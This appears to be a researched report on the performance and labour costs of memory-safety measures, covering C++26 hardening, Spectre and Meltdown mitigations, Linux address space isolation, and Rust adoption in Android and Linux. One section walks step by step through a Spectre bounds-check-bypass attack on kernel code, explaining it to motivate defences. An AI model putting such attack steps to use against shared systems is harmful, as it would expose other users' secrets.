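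On this account, the early tests could be accurate for the compilers of the time and still be a poor predictor of how much the checks would slow programs once they were widely used. Yasuda supports this in her talk, crediting languages that always check bounds with driving improvements in LLVM that C++ programs then also received. Apple had also written a fast implementation of the checks for libc++, and Microsoft had added similar checks to its own library long before.

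One engineer discussing Carruth's article said that LLVM had long lagged behind GCC, a rival compiler, in working out the range of values an integer can take, which a compiler needs to know to remove a bounds check. Another recalled that LLVM's early leadership opposed investing in this because it would slow compilation, so part of the delay was unrelated to anyone's opinion of bounds checks. A third saw similar neglect in hardware, saying that processors were once poor at predicting jumps to variable addresses, which are rare in C, and that many other languages became a little faster when processors improved.

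Without measurements of the same services from, say, 2012, nobody can tell how much of the old estimate was a mistake and how much was real overhead that later fell. The argument also applies better to some protections than to others. SoftBound and Intel's MPX spent much of their time loading bounds from tables, and a compiler that is better at optimizing integer comparisons removes only some of that work.

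Carruth doesn't think temporal safety will follow the same path. A bounds check can use the length a vector already stores, but an ordinary pointer doesn't record whether its object still exists. Yasuda lists several ways to supply that record or do without it, including garbage collection, counting the pointers to each object, and numbering objects as CETS does. Their overhead has fallen a lot, but she puts it at several times that of bounds checks. They are also harder for a compiler to remove, because any function it cannot examine might free the object.

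Google has instead looked for temporal errors before the program runs. Its engineers extended Clang's warnings about pointers that outlive their objects, fixed about a thousand violations, and then made the compiler reject new ones. These checks add no running time, but Yasuda estimates that they would have prevented only about 17% of the use-after-free errors that Google detects in production. Rust's compiler prevents almost all such errors by restricting how programs may share and change data, but Yasuda sees a large gap between those restrictions and the way C++ works.

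### What C++26 standardises

The C++ standards committee finished its technical work on C++26 in March 2026, and the new edition includes library hardening. Varlamov and Dionne (2025) proposed the hardening in *Standard library hardening* after building and deploying the checks in libc++. They argued that there is too much security-critical C++ to rewrite, and that rewriting it would introduce new bugs. They also preferred a small set of checks that many programs would use over a larger set that few people would turn on.

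The proposal uses preconditions, which are conditions that must hold when a program calls a library function. For v[n], the precondition is that n is less than the length of v. C++26 labels some preconditions as hardened. A hardened implementation, meaning a compiler and library with the feature turned on, must check these before the function has any other observable effect.

The checks that Dargo (2026) lists in *C++26* cover indexing into vectors, strings and several other containers, taking the first or last element of an empty container, and reading an empty optional. They also cover spans, which join a pointer to a length so that code can refer to part of an array safely.

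The original wording allowed a hardened implementation to record a failed check and continue into undefined behaviour. Voutilainen, Wakely and colleagues (2025), in *Standard library hardening should not use the 'observe' semantic*, proposed to forbid this, and Varlamov and Dionne agreed that it was a bug in their design. Under the corrected rule, the faulty library call cannot continue after a failed check.

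Sutter (2026), a member of the committee, writes that existing code gains these protections when programmers recompile it as C++26. The bounds checks, however, depend on the compiler, because the standard lets each vendor decide whether to harden its implementation and how users turn hardening on. Without hardening, an out-of-range index is still undefined behaviour. LLVM's libc++ documentation gives "none" as the default hardening level unless a vendor chooses another. In May 2026, Dargo found that the GCC and Microsoft compilers supported only part of the feature.

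### What remains unchecked

Some library functions are difficult to check. A sorting function, for example, takes markers for the start and end of the data, and the library often cannot determine whether both belong to the same container. Varlamov and Dionne left out such functions, along with containers that find values by key. Varlamov (2026) has since proposed more checks, including one for functions that find the smallest value in a range, which can read memory past the end of the range if it is empty.

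Pointers that a program takes from a container are a larger gap:

```cpp
std::vector<int> v = {1, 2, 3};
int* p = &v[0];
v.push_back(4);     /* may move the data and free the old memory */
int x = *p;         /* may read freed memory */
```

The index 0 is valid, so the check on the second line passes. Adding a fourth number may then move the vector to a larger block of memory. If it does, p still points to the old block, and the hardened library does not check p again.

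Google's next step, a programming model called Safe Buffers, deals with plain pointers that can go out of bounds. danakj (2022), in *C++ Safe Buffers*, an engineer on Chrome's security team, describes the proposal as library hardening plus changes to the compiler. The compiler warns about code that does arithmetic on a plain pointer or uses it as an array, and the programmer replaces the pointer with a container or a span. The function fromPointer would become:

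```cpp
int fromSpan(std::span<const int> s, size_t i) {
    return s[i];      // hardened library checks i
}
```

The change is small, but every caller now has to supply a length along with the address. LLVM's *C++ Safe Buffers* warns that this is not a "push-button" solution. Google has about ten million pointer declarations, and the code that creates an array is often far from the code that uses it. Its engineers are therefore building tools that trace pointers through the whole codebase and make many of the changes automatically. As they convert more pointers, the same servers will run more checks, and Google can then measure how much of its low overhead came from checking only containers.

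Converted code can still contain unchecked steps. Dawn, a Google graphics project, keeps a list of its exceptions, and in some places its programmers build a span from a pointer and a length they supply themselves. If that length is wrong, every later check on the span uses the wrong limit.

Apple has applied a stricter set of C++ rules to about four million lines of WebKit, Safari's browser engine. Sutter quotes a presentation in which Apple's Oliver Hunt told the committee that the current rules would have prevented most of WebKit's past exploits.

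## Spectre mitigations and what operators chose to pay

In late 2017 researchers discovered that a processor can read a value past the end of an array before a bounds check has finished and leave a trace that an attacker can measure. Processors from every major vendor had the flaw. During 2018 operating systems and browsers introduced defences that slowed some programs by well over 10%. Szekeres and colleagues had earlier found that protections with a slowdown above 10% seldom gained wide use.

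### How Spectre gets past a bounds check

A processor takes far longer to fetch a value from main memory than to do a simple calculation. Speculative execution lets it guess which instructions come next and run them while it waits. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but it does not remove any data those instructions brought into the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor.

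Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, a doctoral thesis from MIT, illustrates the attack with code like this:

```c
if (index < array_size) {                   /* correct bounds check */
    int v = array2[array1[index] * 256];
}
```

Suppose this code is in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can reach all of the computer's memory. An attacker's program can call it and choose the index. The attack then works as follows:

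1. The attacker calls the code many times with valid indexes, so the processor learns to predict that the check will pass.
2. The attacker forces array_size out of the cache, so that the processor has to wait for it.
3. The attacker calls the code with an index far past the end of array1, where a secret byte is stored. Say the byte is 83, the code for the letter S.
4. While the processor waits for array_size, it predicts that the check will pass. It reads the 83, multiplies it by 256 and loads element 21,248 of array2 into the cache.
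5. The value of array_size arrives, the check fails, and the processor discards the results of both reads. Element 21,248 stays in the cache.
6. The attacker measures how long it takes to reach each of the 256 elements that the code could have loaded. The fast one reveals that the secret was 83.

The code broke no rule of C, because the bounds check rejected the access and the program never received the value. Rewriting the code in a memory-safe language would not remove the problem, because the processor can mispredict that language's bounds checks too.

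The first variant of Spectre misleads the processor about whether a check will pass, and the second misleads it about where a jump will go. Spectre attacks reveal data but do not change it, according to *Spectre Side Channels* in the Linux kernel documentation. Meltdown, disclosed at the same time, needs no suitable code in the kernel. On most Intel processors of the time, and some from IBM and Arm, an ordinary program could read kernel memory speculatively before the processor enforced the rule against it.

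### What the mitigations do

These attacks matter when two parties that do not trust each other share a processor, such as a program and the kernel, two websites open in one browser, or two customers of a cloud provider. Most mitigations therefore do extra work each time the processor switches from one party's code to the other's.

Page-table isolation blocks Meltdown. The processor uses a page table to find each part of a program's memory. Operating systems used to list the kernel's memory in every program's table and mark it off limits, which made entering the kernel quick. With isolation, the program's table leaves out almost all of the kernel's memory, so the processor cannot reach it even when speculating. However, the processor must switch tables whenever the program calls the kernel, and switch back afterwards.

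Retpolines defend against the second variant of Spectre. When a program jumps to an address held in memory, the processor predicts the destination from a record of earlier jumps. An attacker can plant false entries in that record to make the kernel speculatively run code of the attacker's choice. A retpoline replaces the jump with a sequence of instructions that stops further speculation. The processor must then wait for the actual destination at each of these jumps, which slows both the switch into the kernel and the kernel's work afterward.

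Branch-predictor barriers stop one program from manipulating how the processor predicts another program's jumps. When the processor switches between programs, the barrier erases the record of past jumps. Erasing it takes time, and the next program runs slowly at first because the processor has to build a new record.

For mitigations that work at the boundary, a rough formula gives the overhead:

overhead = crossings per second × extra seconds per crossing

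Suppose a mitigation adds 0.2 microseconds to each kernel call. The overhead is 20% for a program that makes a million calls per second of work, but 0.02% for one that makes a thousand. A single average for the slowdown from Spectre mitigations would therefore mean very little.

### Ten times cheaper in the kernel, unchanged in the browser

The thesis includes a 2022 study by Behrens, Belay and Kaashoek, *Performance Evolution of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*. They tested five Intel and three AMD processors released between 2014 and 2021. On each, they ran Linux with its default mitigations, then switched these off one after another to measure how much time each took. Speeds varied by a couple of per cent between runs, so they repeated every test until the average was precise enough to show small differences.

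| Test | Boundary it crosses | Overhead of default mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| LEBench, basic kernel operations | Program to kernel | From over 30% on older Intel processors to under 3% on the newest |
| Octane 2, JavaScript in Firefox | Website to browser | 15 to 25% on all generations |
| LEBench inside a virtual machine | Virtual machine to host | Within 3% either way |
| PARSEC, heavy calculation | Almost none | Usually within 0.5% either way |

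The kernel overhead fell mainly because newer processors don't need the mitigations that caused the most slowdown. For example, Intel redesigned its processors so that programs can't speculatively read kernel memory, and Linux leaves page-table isolation off on the new ones. The individual mitigations that remained did not become consistently faster. Operators therefore had to buy new hardware to avoid most of the slowdown.

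JavaScript did not benefit because its overhead comes from attacks that the new processors still allow. About half of it comes from defences against the first variant of Spectre, including index masking. Before each array access, Firefox adds the equivalent of this line:

```c
i = (i < length) ? i : 0;     /* index masking */
x = v[i];
```

The browser compiles the masking line into an instruction that picks one of two values, with no branch for the processor to predict. An out-of-range index becomes 0, so even a speculative read stays inside the array. But the processor must wait for the length before it can compute i, and it can't start fetching v[i] until it has i. Each wait is short, but the waits add up because Octane accesses arrays many millions of times.

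Linux treats the same flaw differently. Kernel developers look for vulnerable code and protect each place by hand, which had no measurable effect on LEBench. This approach resembles a patch, while the browser's resembles a structural fix. The browser cannot inspect every website's code in advance, so it protects all array accesses, which slows each one. The kernel's method adds almost no overhead but depends on developers finding all the places that matter. The two tests run different workloads, so the results don't show how much masking every array access would slow the kernel.

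*Looking At The Linux Performance Two Years After Spectre / Meltdown Mitigations*, from the Linux benchmarking website Phoronix, found a similar improvement on newer processors. Two older Xeon server processors ran at 77% and 79% of their unprotected speed. At 77%, a job takes 30% longer. Older desktop processors ran at 84 to 88%, and a newer server processor with protections in hardware ran at 95%. These averages cover only tests that the mitigations affect, so they overstate the slowdown for a typical mix of work.

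In 2022 Behrens was cautiously optimistic because the attacks that still caused significant overhead on new processors all dated from 2018 or earlier. Manufacturers had quickly fixed the later ones in hardware, or software had blocked them with negligible slowdown. But in Phoronix's *The Surprising Spectre BHI Mitigation Performance Impact On Meteor Lake* (2026), an Intel processor from December 2023 ran at 93% of its launch speed. One possible cause is a set of mitigations for Branch History Injection, a later form of Spectre, that arrived after people had bought the processor. Two years of other software changes also separate the measurements, so the mitigations may not account for the whole drop.

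### Results by kind of work

The most detailed recent figures come from Graz University of Technology. In *Systematic Analysis of Kernel Security Performance and Energy Costs*, Rauscher, Herzog and colleagues (2025) began with 1,616 patches for Linux vulnerabilities and built the kernel with and without each one. Running every benchmark 100 times on all 3,232 kernels would have taken 3.7 years, so they set breakpoints, which report when a program reaches a given line, on the lines each patch had changed. They then tested each patch only with benchmarks that reached those lines.

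Ordinary patches can have very little effect on speed. One that added checks to UDP, a protocol for sending network messages, increased the running time of a UDP test by 1.5%. Another, which corrected an error in pipes, which are channels between programs, made the pipe test 0.6% faster.

The mitigations for processor flaws could be far more expensive. Rauscher and colleagues count 20 of them for x86, the processor family that Intel and AMD make, including alternative settings for the same attack. The table gives the extra running time for four of these settings:

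| Test | Page-table isolation | Retpolines | Clearing processor buffers | Strictest Retbleed setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context switching | 87% | 3.6% | 96% | 972% |
| Signals between programs | 57% | 4.1% | 62% | 734% |
| UDP messages | 15% | 26% | 18% | 347% |
| Creating files | 1.5% | 3.8% | 1.6% | 12% |
| Apache web server | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |

Clearing processor buffers defends against attacks that read data left in them. Retbleed is a later attack related to Spectre's second variant. The strictest mitigation setting for it erases the record of past jumps every time the processor enters the kernel, which makes a context-switching test take almost eleven times as long.

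These percentages show how much each setting slows a system when an operator turns it on, not the slowdown most people experienced. Linux enables only the mitigations its developers consider necessary for a given processor, and the first three tests repeat one small operation as fast as possible, which few real programs do.

The zero slowdowns measured for Apache look too low, since a web server calls the kernel for every request. With the strictest Retbleed setting, Apache's running time barely changed but its energy use fell by 7.1%. One explanation would be that the test runs for a fixed time, so a slower server handles fewer requests in the same running time. The file-creation test is probably a better guide to the slowdown in programs that use the kernel moderately.

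Mitigations can increase energy use by a larger percentage than running time. Page-table isolation made a test of network traffic within one machine 8.3% slower but increased its energy use by 16%. An earlier paper, *The Price of Meltdown and Spectre* (Herzog, Reif and colleagues, 2021), reported energy overheads of up to 72%, depending on the application. Data centres pay for electricity as well as processors, so measuring only time can understate their costs.

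### Address space isolation

Most of the 20 mitigations block one kind of attack, so developers have more work to do each time a new kind appears. Address space isolation (ASI) is an attempt to protect against many kinds at once by keeping secrets where speculative execution cannot reach them.

Behrens and colleagues had already built an experimental kernel, Ward, on this principle. It relies on what they call the Unmapped Speculation Contract: memory absent from the current page table and from earlier ones cannot affect the traces that speculation leaves behind. While serving a program, Ward normally uses a page table containing only that program's memory and related kernel data. An attacker who misleads the processor at that point cannot reach other programs' secrets, so Ward can skip several mitigations. It switches to the full table and applies them only when it needs other memory. On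 older processors, this removed up to half of the mitigations' overhead.

ASI brings a similar design to Linux. In *MM Alignment* (2025), Brendan Jackman, the Google engineer who leads the work, compares it to a more ambitious version of page-table isolation. Page-table isolation hides the kernel from programs, whereas ASI also hides sensitive data from most of the kernel. The kernel starts in a restricted address space, where the page table leaves out the sensitive data. If it tries to use a missing page, the processor raises a fault and the kernel switches to the unrestricted space, applying whatever security measures the processor needs. The overhead depends mostly on how often this happens.

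Address Space Isolation (ASI) slowed file reads. Linux keeps the contents of recently used files in memory, and ASI left them out of the kernel's restricted address space because they may belong to another user. The kernel therefore had to leave that space to copy the data each time a program read from a file. In a test of random reads from files held in memory, ASI reduced the number of reads per second by 70%.

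Jackman solved this by making the necessary pages visible briefly. The kernel adds them to a small region that only one processor core can use, copies the data, and removes them immediately, so it never has to leave the restricted space. In *First steps for ASI* (2025), a message to the kernel developers, Jackman reported that the loss had shrunk to 13%, a drop from about 1,003,000 reads per second to 872,000. Compiling the kernel took 7.6% longer on an ordinary system and 5.8% longer inside a virtual machine.

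Jackman deliberately made this test harsh by having the kernel erase the processor's record of past jumps whenever it left the restricted space, although no known flaw in that processor required it. Without this step, the slowdown in compiling the kernel was 5.0%. Jackman attributed almost all of that remaining slowdown to unnecessary exits from the restricted space, some of which Google's internal version already avoids. Even so, he did not consider a 13% loss acceptable, and presented the prototype as evidence that the problem could be solved.

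### Why ASI has been slow to enter Linux

As of August 2025, Google used ASI only for virtual machines, which are probably the easiest place to start. A virtual machine spends most of its time running its own code. Behrens measured only tens of thousands of exits to the host per second in a test that made heavy use of a virtual disk, compared with millions of kernel calls per second in LEBench. Jackman says Google had not yet run into the file-reading problem internally.

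*Address Space Isolation is ready* (Jackman, 2025) reports that the maintainers of Linux's x86 code were not interested in a version of address space isolation (ASI) that protected only virtual machines, because they would still have to write separate mitigations for attacks by ordinary programs. One maintainer, Dave Hansen, asked for a "line of sight" to a version that could also cover ordinary programs at an acceptable speed. This condition is demanding but reasonable, because ASI would add a lot of complicated code to the kernel, and much of its value to the maintainers is that they could stop writing other code.

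The file-reading prototype was meant to meet that condition. Lorenzo Stoakes, a memory-management developer, found the approach sensible but wanted the overhead to fall significantly, since a loss of this size "could really add up at scale". He suggested merging a minimal version that stayed off unless users enabled it. In September 2025 Jackman posted 21 patches. Hansen, replying to one of Jackman's changes to memory allocation, said the work should go no further without clear agreement from at least one memory-management maintainer.

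By May 2026, ASI mainly needed more reviewers. LWN's *Leading items* (2026) reports that Jackman had received positive feedback but that progress was slow, partly because few people had reviewed his patches, which he admitted were dauntingly large. He was dividing them into smaller pieces. On 26 July 2026 he posted the third version of a 26-patch series that would let the kernel efficiently allocate memory missing from its usual page table. Both ASI and a separate project to protect virtual machines need this ability, so the patches are useful even if ASI is never merged. ASI itself was still not part of Linux.

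The order of the work makes it harder to finish. The twelve-step plan in slides for the Linux Plumbers Conference doesn't make ASI the default or start removing other mitigations until step nine. Until then, maintainers would have to look after both the new code and the old. One possible gain, according to the slides, is that the version that protects ordinary programs also blocks VMSCAPE, a recently published attack on virtual-machine hosts.

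### What operators left on and what they switched off

Linux turned most mitigations on by default, including page-table isolation and retpolines on the processors that needed them. Operators who installed updates and kept the default settings therefore got both the protection and the slowdown.

Linux leaves two Spectre mitigations off by default because they greatly reduce performance. The first is for Speculative Store Bypass, an attack that reveals recently written data. The only defence against it is a processor setting that slows programs severely. Behrens explains that Linux applies this setting only to programs that ask for it, because of the slowdown and because the attack is difficult. The second is turning off hyperthreading, which lets one processor core run two streams of instructions at once. On some processors, this is the only way to fully prevent leaks between the two streams.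 Linux leaves hyperthreading on because its developers considered the risk acceptable given the performance that would be lost.

Linux used to turn on the store-bypass defence by default for any program, such as Firefox, that used a common sandboxing feature. It stopped doing so in version 5.16, released in January 2022. Firefox could still request the defence itself, but its releases did not at the time of Behrens's thesis.

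Operators can also disable the processor mitigations together with a single Linux setting, "mitigations=off". Phoronix's *Intel CPU Security Mitigation Costs From Haswell Through Panther Lake* (2026) compared performance under the default and this setting on laptops from more than a decade of Intel designs. A reader of Bruce Schneier's security blog described choosing machine by machine. He kept the mitigations on the laptop he used for browsing, but turned them off on powerful computers that ran models and had no internet access, where he saw differences of up to 30%. This is one person's account, but the reasoning fits the threat, because an attacker first has to get code onto the machine.

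In 2025 Intel and Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, agreed to drop a Spectre mitigation from software that lets programs use Intel graphics processors for general calculation. The change could make these programs up to 20% faster, and Canonical planned to include it in Ubuntu 25.10. It applied to programs using the OpenCL and Level Zero interfaces, so most games would not benefit.

Club386's *Intel Arc GPUs gain 20% compute performance when disabling security mitigations* reproduces a statement by Shane McKee, a software engineer at Canonical, explaining the companies' reasons. The kernel already defended against Spectre, and anyone building the graphics software for a modified kernel without those defences would see a warning. The companies concluded that the extra layer no longer improved security enough to justify the slowdown. Slashdot's *Ubuntu To Disable Intel Graphics Security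 Mitigations To Boost GPU Performance* quotes Phoronix as reporting that Intel's own ready-made packages already left the mitigation out for performance reasons, while Ubuntu's had included it.

Schneier (2025), in *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections*, agreed with the decision, arguing that these attacks are hard to carry out and that attackers have much easier options. Clive Robinson, a commenter, objected that this assumes researchers have already found all the important attacks of this type. Branch History Injection and VMSCAPE support his point, since both appeared years after the original Spectre. But the argument for dropping the graphics mitigation also rests on Canonical keeping the kernel's protection. Removing this second layer is a smaller risk than turning everything off.

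### Why the industry accepted these costs

Szekeres and colleagues recommended using processor-heavy programs to test whether a defense stays within the 10% limit. On such programs, Behrens found that Linux's default Spectre mitigations caused almost no slowdown, so they would have appeared to meet the limit easily. But developers imposed slowdowns of far more than 10% by default on JavaScript and on programs that constantly call the kernel.

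The best-documented reason is that operators had no faster alternative. Behrens states that on processors designed before 2018, operating systems could prevent the attacks only with software mitigations that had high performance overhead. Ward later showed that a redesigned kernel could avoid some of this overhead, but nobody could have replaced Linux with an experimental kernel in 2018, so most operators had to either accept slower computers or leave them exposed.

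Behrens also documents that the mitigations were meant to restore guarantees that operating systems and browsers already provided. People relied on websites being unable to read each other's data and on programs being unable to read each other's memory. A bounds check in C adds a guarantee that the language never offered. Companies would probably accept a larger slowdown to restore an existing guarantee than to add a new one, but this is an inference.

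The threat was unusually direct for cloud companies because they rent parts of the same computer to customers who have no reason to trust each other. They could hardly sell the service if one customer could read another's secrets. The technical danger is documented, and Google's decision to start with virtual machines is consistent with this concern. That pressure from cloud companies led to the early defaults is again an inference.

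The timing of the disclosure may also have influenced the decision, though this is an inference from the recorded dates. Researchers revealed Meltdown and the first two variants of Spectre together, and the first software mitigations followed in 2018. Memory errors, by contrast, had surfaced one bug at a time over decades, and vendors could patch each one.

Spectre mitigations spread partly because few organizations had to decide to adopt them. A handful of processor manufacturers, operating-system developers and browser makers could protect most of the world's computers through updates, and users got the slowdown unless they acted to avoid it. With the memory-safety tools of 2013, each software developer would have had to choose the protection separately.

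Compatibility probably also helped adoption. Existing programs could run on a kernel with page-table isolation and retpolines without being edited or recompiled. These mitigations slowed some programs at least as much as WIT or control-flow integrity had, but without those tools' compatibility problems, and developers adopted them quickly. Spectre differed from memory errors in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive, but it suggests that a slowdown above 10% was not enough on its own to prevent adoption.

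## What it has cost to move away from C and C++

Checking for temporal errors while a program runs still adds a lot of overhead, but Rust, a language for the same kind of low-level work as C++, catches most of them before the program runs. The Rust code below keeps a pointer into a vector that then grows, which is the same mistake that hardened libc++ misses.

```rust
let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
let p = &v[0];
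v.push(4);              // the compiler rejects this line
println!("{}", p);
```

Rust lets a program have either several readers of a piece of data or one writer, but not both at once. Here p is still reading from v when push would change it, so the program does not compile. This rule adds nothing to the running time. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) describes Rust's speed and memory use as competitive with C's. Most of the burden of adopting Rust is therefore human work, and the amount depends on what happens to the existing code.

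| Strategy | Main cost | Memory errors in the old code |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite everything | Engineers' time, and new bugs in code that used to work | Go when the old code goes |
| Write only new code in Rust | A long-lived boundary between two languages | Stay until someone finds them |
| Translate automatically | Computing, and evidence that the translation is correct | Go only if the result is safe Rust |

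### Rewriting by hand

Wallach, who manages research on this problem at DARPA, the US military's research agency, cites an industry estimate that rewriting one billion lines of code would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. Apple's bounds-checking extension to C takes about one hour of work per 2,000 lines. At $100 an hour, annotating a billion lines would cost $50 million, one 20,000th as much. Apple's extension provides only spatial safety, and the trillion-dollar figure is very rough, but the gap helps explain why companies with a lot of C avoid full rewrites.

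A rewrite can also introduce bugs. Old programs contain years of fixes for unusual cases that nobody documented, and a rewrite may leave some out. Ubuntu has replaced the basic Linux commands for copying, moving and deleting files with Rust versions. According to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026), Ubuntu's Rust tools drew 44 security advisories, none of them for memory errors, which Rust is designed to prevent.

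Rust programs can also fail by stopping. In November 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had an outage. Wallach traces it to Rust code that tried to take a value from an empty "Option", Rust's counterpart to the C++ optional. Stopping is safer than reading the wrong memory, but the customers still lost service. Campos Ortiz (2026) reports in *Linus Torvalds, creador de Linux, advierte sobre los límites de Rust* that Torvalds, the creator of Linux, recognises Rust's advantages over C but warns that it cannot prevent logic errors.

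Rewriting some code improves security much more than rewriting the rest. A parser turns incoming data, such as an image or a web font, into a form the program can use, so it is often the first code an attacker's data reaches. Wallach says handwritten parsers are arguably the source of 80% of the published vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. Chromium, the open-source browser Chrome is based on, has replaced its parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions.

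### Working in two languages

A company that writes only its new code in Rust avoids most of the rewriting, but the new code has to call the old. Suppose a C library has a function that adds up an array. A Rust programmer would wrap it like this:

```rust
unsafe extern "C" {
    fn sum(p: *const i32, n: usize) -> i32;    // written in C
}

fn safe_sum(v: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    unsafe { sum(v.as_ptr(), v.len()) }
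}
```

"Unsafe" marks code that may do things the Rust compiler cannot check, such as calling a C function. The rest of the program calls the wrapper, safe_sum, and needs no unsafe code of its own. But someone has to write the wrapper and keep it correct. If a C programmer later changes sum so that n means the position of the last element instead of the number of elements, the C and Rust code both still compile, and sum reads one element past the end of the array.

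Programmers also have to learn Rust, including how to organise data so that the compiler accepts it. Google is adding a detailed module on unsafe code to its Rust course. In Linux, the people who know the old code best are often too busy to learn a new language, and newcomers who know Rust need years to learn the old code that well.

Some tools for Rust are still incomplete. Several vendors sell Rust compilers qualified for use in cars, but Wallach lists qualification for aviation, rail and space only as planned. Linux developers can trace Rust functions as the kernel runs, though in December 2025 one developer still wanted the tracing tool to convert the compiler's encoded function names into readable ones. The kernel also depends on Rust features that the language's developers have not yet declared stable, according to the Rust Project's *Rust for Linux*.

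### Why old code can stay where it is

Even if millions of lines of C stay in place, the number of hidden flaws falls once people stop adding new ones, because they keep finding and fixing flaws in the old code.

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) used the version histories of 11 open-source projects, all mainly in C or C++, to estimate how long 5,436 vulnerabilities had been in the code before someone fixed them. Their method can be wrong by years for a single vulnerability, but it works well for averages. On 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origin was known, it overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days.

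The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, the pattern of radioactive decay. The average was 1,501 days, which gives a half-life of 1,041 days, or about 2.9 years. If V0 is the number of hidden flaws at the start and h is the half-life, the number left after time t is:

V(t) = V0 × 2^(−t/h)

For example, 1,000 hidden flaws with a half-life of three years fall to 500 after three years and 250 after six. This calculation makes several assumptions:

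- Nobody adds new flaws to the old code, even while repairing it.
- Every remaining flaw is equally likely to be found in any given year, however old it is, and people keep looking equally hard.
- V0 includes only flaws that someone will eventually find. Alexopoulos and colleagues could not measure the lifetime of a flaw that nobody had discovered.
- Users install the fixes. The study's clock stops when a project corrects its own code, which may be long before the correction reaches a phone or a factory.

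Half-lives also differ between projects. In the table, a project's half-life is its median lifetime, the time by which half of its flaws in the study had been fixed.

| Project | Median lifetime | Left of 1,000 flaws after six years |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 1.6 years | 74 |
| Firefox | 3.0 years | 246 |
| Linux kernel | 3.7 years | 328 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6.9 years | 546 |

The OpenSSL figure is the least reliable, because the project had only 144 usable vulnerabilities and their lifetimes fit the exponential pattern poorly.

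The benefit of switching languages depends on how much new code is safe. If hidden flaws have a three-year half-life, people remove them at a rate of about 23% a year, so a team with 1,000 hidden flaws that adds 231 a year stays at 1,000. If the team writes half of its new code in Rust and adds half as many flaws, it has 625 left after six years, compared with 250 if it adds none.

Alexopoulos and colleagues found no sign that the projects they studied were introducing significantly fewer vulnerabilities over time. The average age of a flaw when it was fixed rose by about 43 days a year. The projects' developers were still writing C and C++, so their experience resembles that of the team that stays at 1,000. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues found that both programs became less vulnerable as they aged, although developers did not necessarily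 write safer new code, which fits the idea that old code improves through repair.

Old code still needs protection while the number of flaws in it falls, because an attacker may need only one of the remaining 250. Hardened libraries can provide some of that protection.

### Android's record

Google's Android team introduced Rust as an alternative to C and C++ for new code and left most of the old code alone. In the first three quarters of 2025, Google's own Android developers added slightly more lines of Rust than of C++, after subtracting the lines they deleted.

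*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities in 2025 for the first time. From 2019 to 2021, the share was above 70%, which Google treats as the industry norm. These figures cover Google's code and open-source code from others, in C, C++, Java, Kotlin and Rust. Google published them in November 2025 but expected the year's final figure to change little, because Android normally allows 90 days for a patch.

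| Measure | Result for Rust |
|---|---|
| Memory-safety flaws per million lines | 0.2, against about 1,000 for C and C++ |
| Medium and large changes that developers had to undo | About a quarter of the C++ rate |
| Revisions before approval, for changes of similar size | About 20% fewer than for C++ |
| Time in code review | About 25% less than for C++ |

Undoing a change, known as a rollback, can delay other teams and lead to an investigation. Vander Stoep concludes that the safer language is now also the faster one to work in. If so, this structural fix saves development effort on new code, at least after the initial investment.

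The flaw density is based on one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust. Android's developers found it in unsafe code in an image library called CrabbyAVIF and fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator would also have made it impossible to exploit, because the allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages that the program may not touch. The overflow ran into one of these pages and caused a crash.

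About 4% of Android's Rust, roughly 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as faulty as Android's C and C++, they would contain about 200 memory-safety flaws, but the developers had found only one.

### What Google's comparison can support

Android's Rust code is younger than much of its C and C++, which gives people less time to find flaws, but this cannot explain much of the difference. If every line of Rust were two years old and its flaws had the half-life that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, people would have found about 38% of them so far. The one flaw found in five million lines would then imply a total of two or three, or about 0.5 per million lines. That is roughly 2,000 times lower than Google's figure for C and C++.

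Chance could matter more, because the estimate is based on one flaw. Even if the true density were five times higher, developers would find at most one flaw about 4% of the time. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but a difference of several hundred times is hard to dismiss, particularly since the compiler rejects most of these errors.

The figures for reviews and rollbacks are weaker evidence about the language itself. Google compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of its own developers, which rules out some obvious explanations, but it didn't assign the work at random. Teams may choose Rust for new, self-contained components and use C++ when they have to change old, tangled ones, and those changes would take longer to review in any language. A fairer test would randomly assign comparable tasks to be written in Rust or C++.

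The comparison also starts after Google had made much of its investment in Rust. Vander Stoep suspects that reviews of Rust became faster between 2023 and 2024 because the team had become more expert, so earlier reviews were presumably slower in part because the team was still learning. The published figures do not give the cost of training, wrappers or tools. Google can spread those costs over a very large product, whereas a company with ten programmers might wait much longer to recover them.

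### The dispute in Linux

Linux began accepting Rust as an experiment, mainly for drivers, the parts of the kernel that control devices. Most drivers need direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device move data to and from main memory without going through the processor. In January 2025 Abdiel Janulgue posted a Rust wrapper for the kernel's DMA functions. Christoph Hellwig, who helped maintain those functions, rejected it with the message "No rust code in kernel/dma, please", although the wrapper was in a different directory.

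*Resistance to Rust abstractions for DMA mapping* (Corbet, 2025) describes a dispute over a Rust wrapper for Linux's DMA functions. Hellwig objected to adding any second language to Linux, not just Rust, arguing that it would make the kernel impossible to maintain. He wanted Rust developers to keep the wrapper in their own drivers. Danilo Krummrich, one of those developers, replied that they had written a single wrapper for all Rust drivers and would maintain it themselves. If each driver had its own copy, developers would have to repair every copy when the DMA functions changed.

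A reader of Corbet's article defended Hellwig on practical grounds. If a C developer subtly changes how a DMA function behaves and some Rust drivers fail, the reader argued, people will trace the fault to that change and complain to the C developer, no matter who has promised to maintain the wrapper. Jason Gunthorpe, another kernel developer, pointed out that a Rust build problem had already delayed one set of changes. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, attributed that delay to a tooling problem that people had missed over the holidays.

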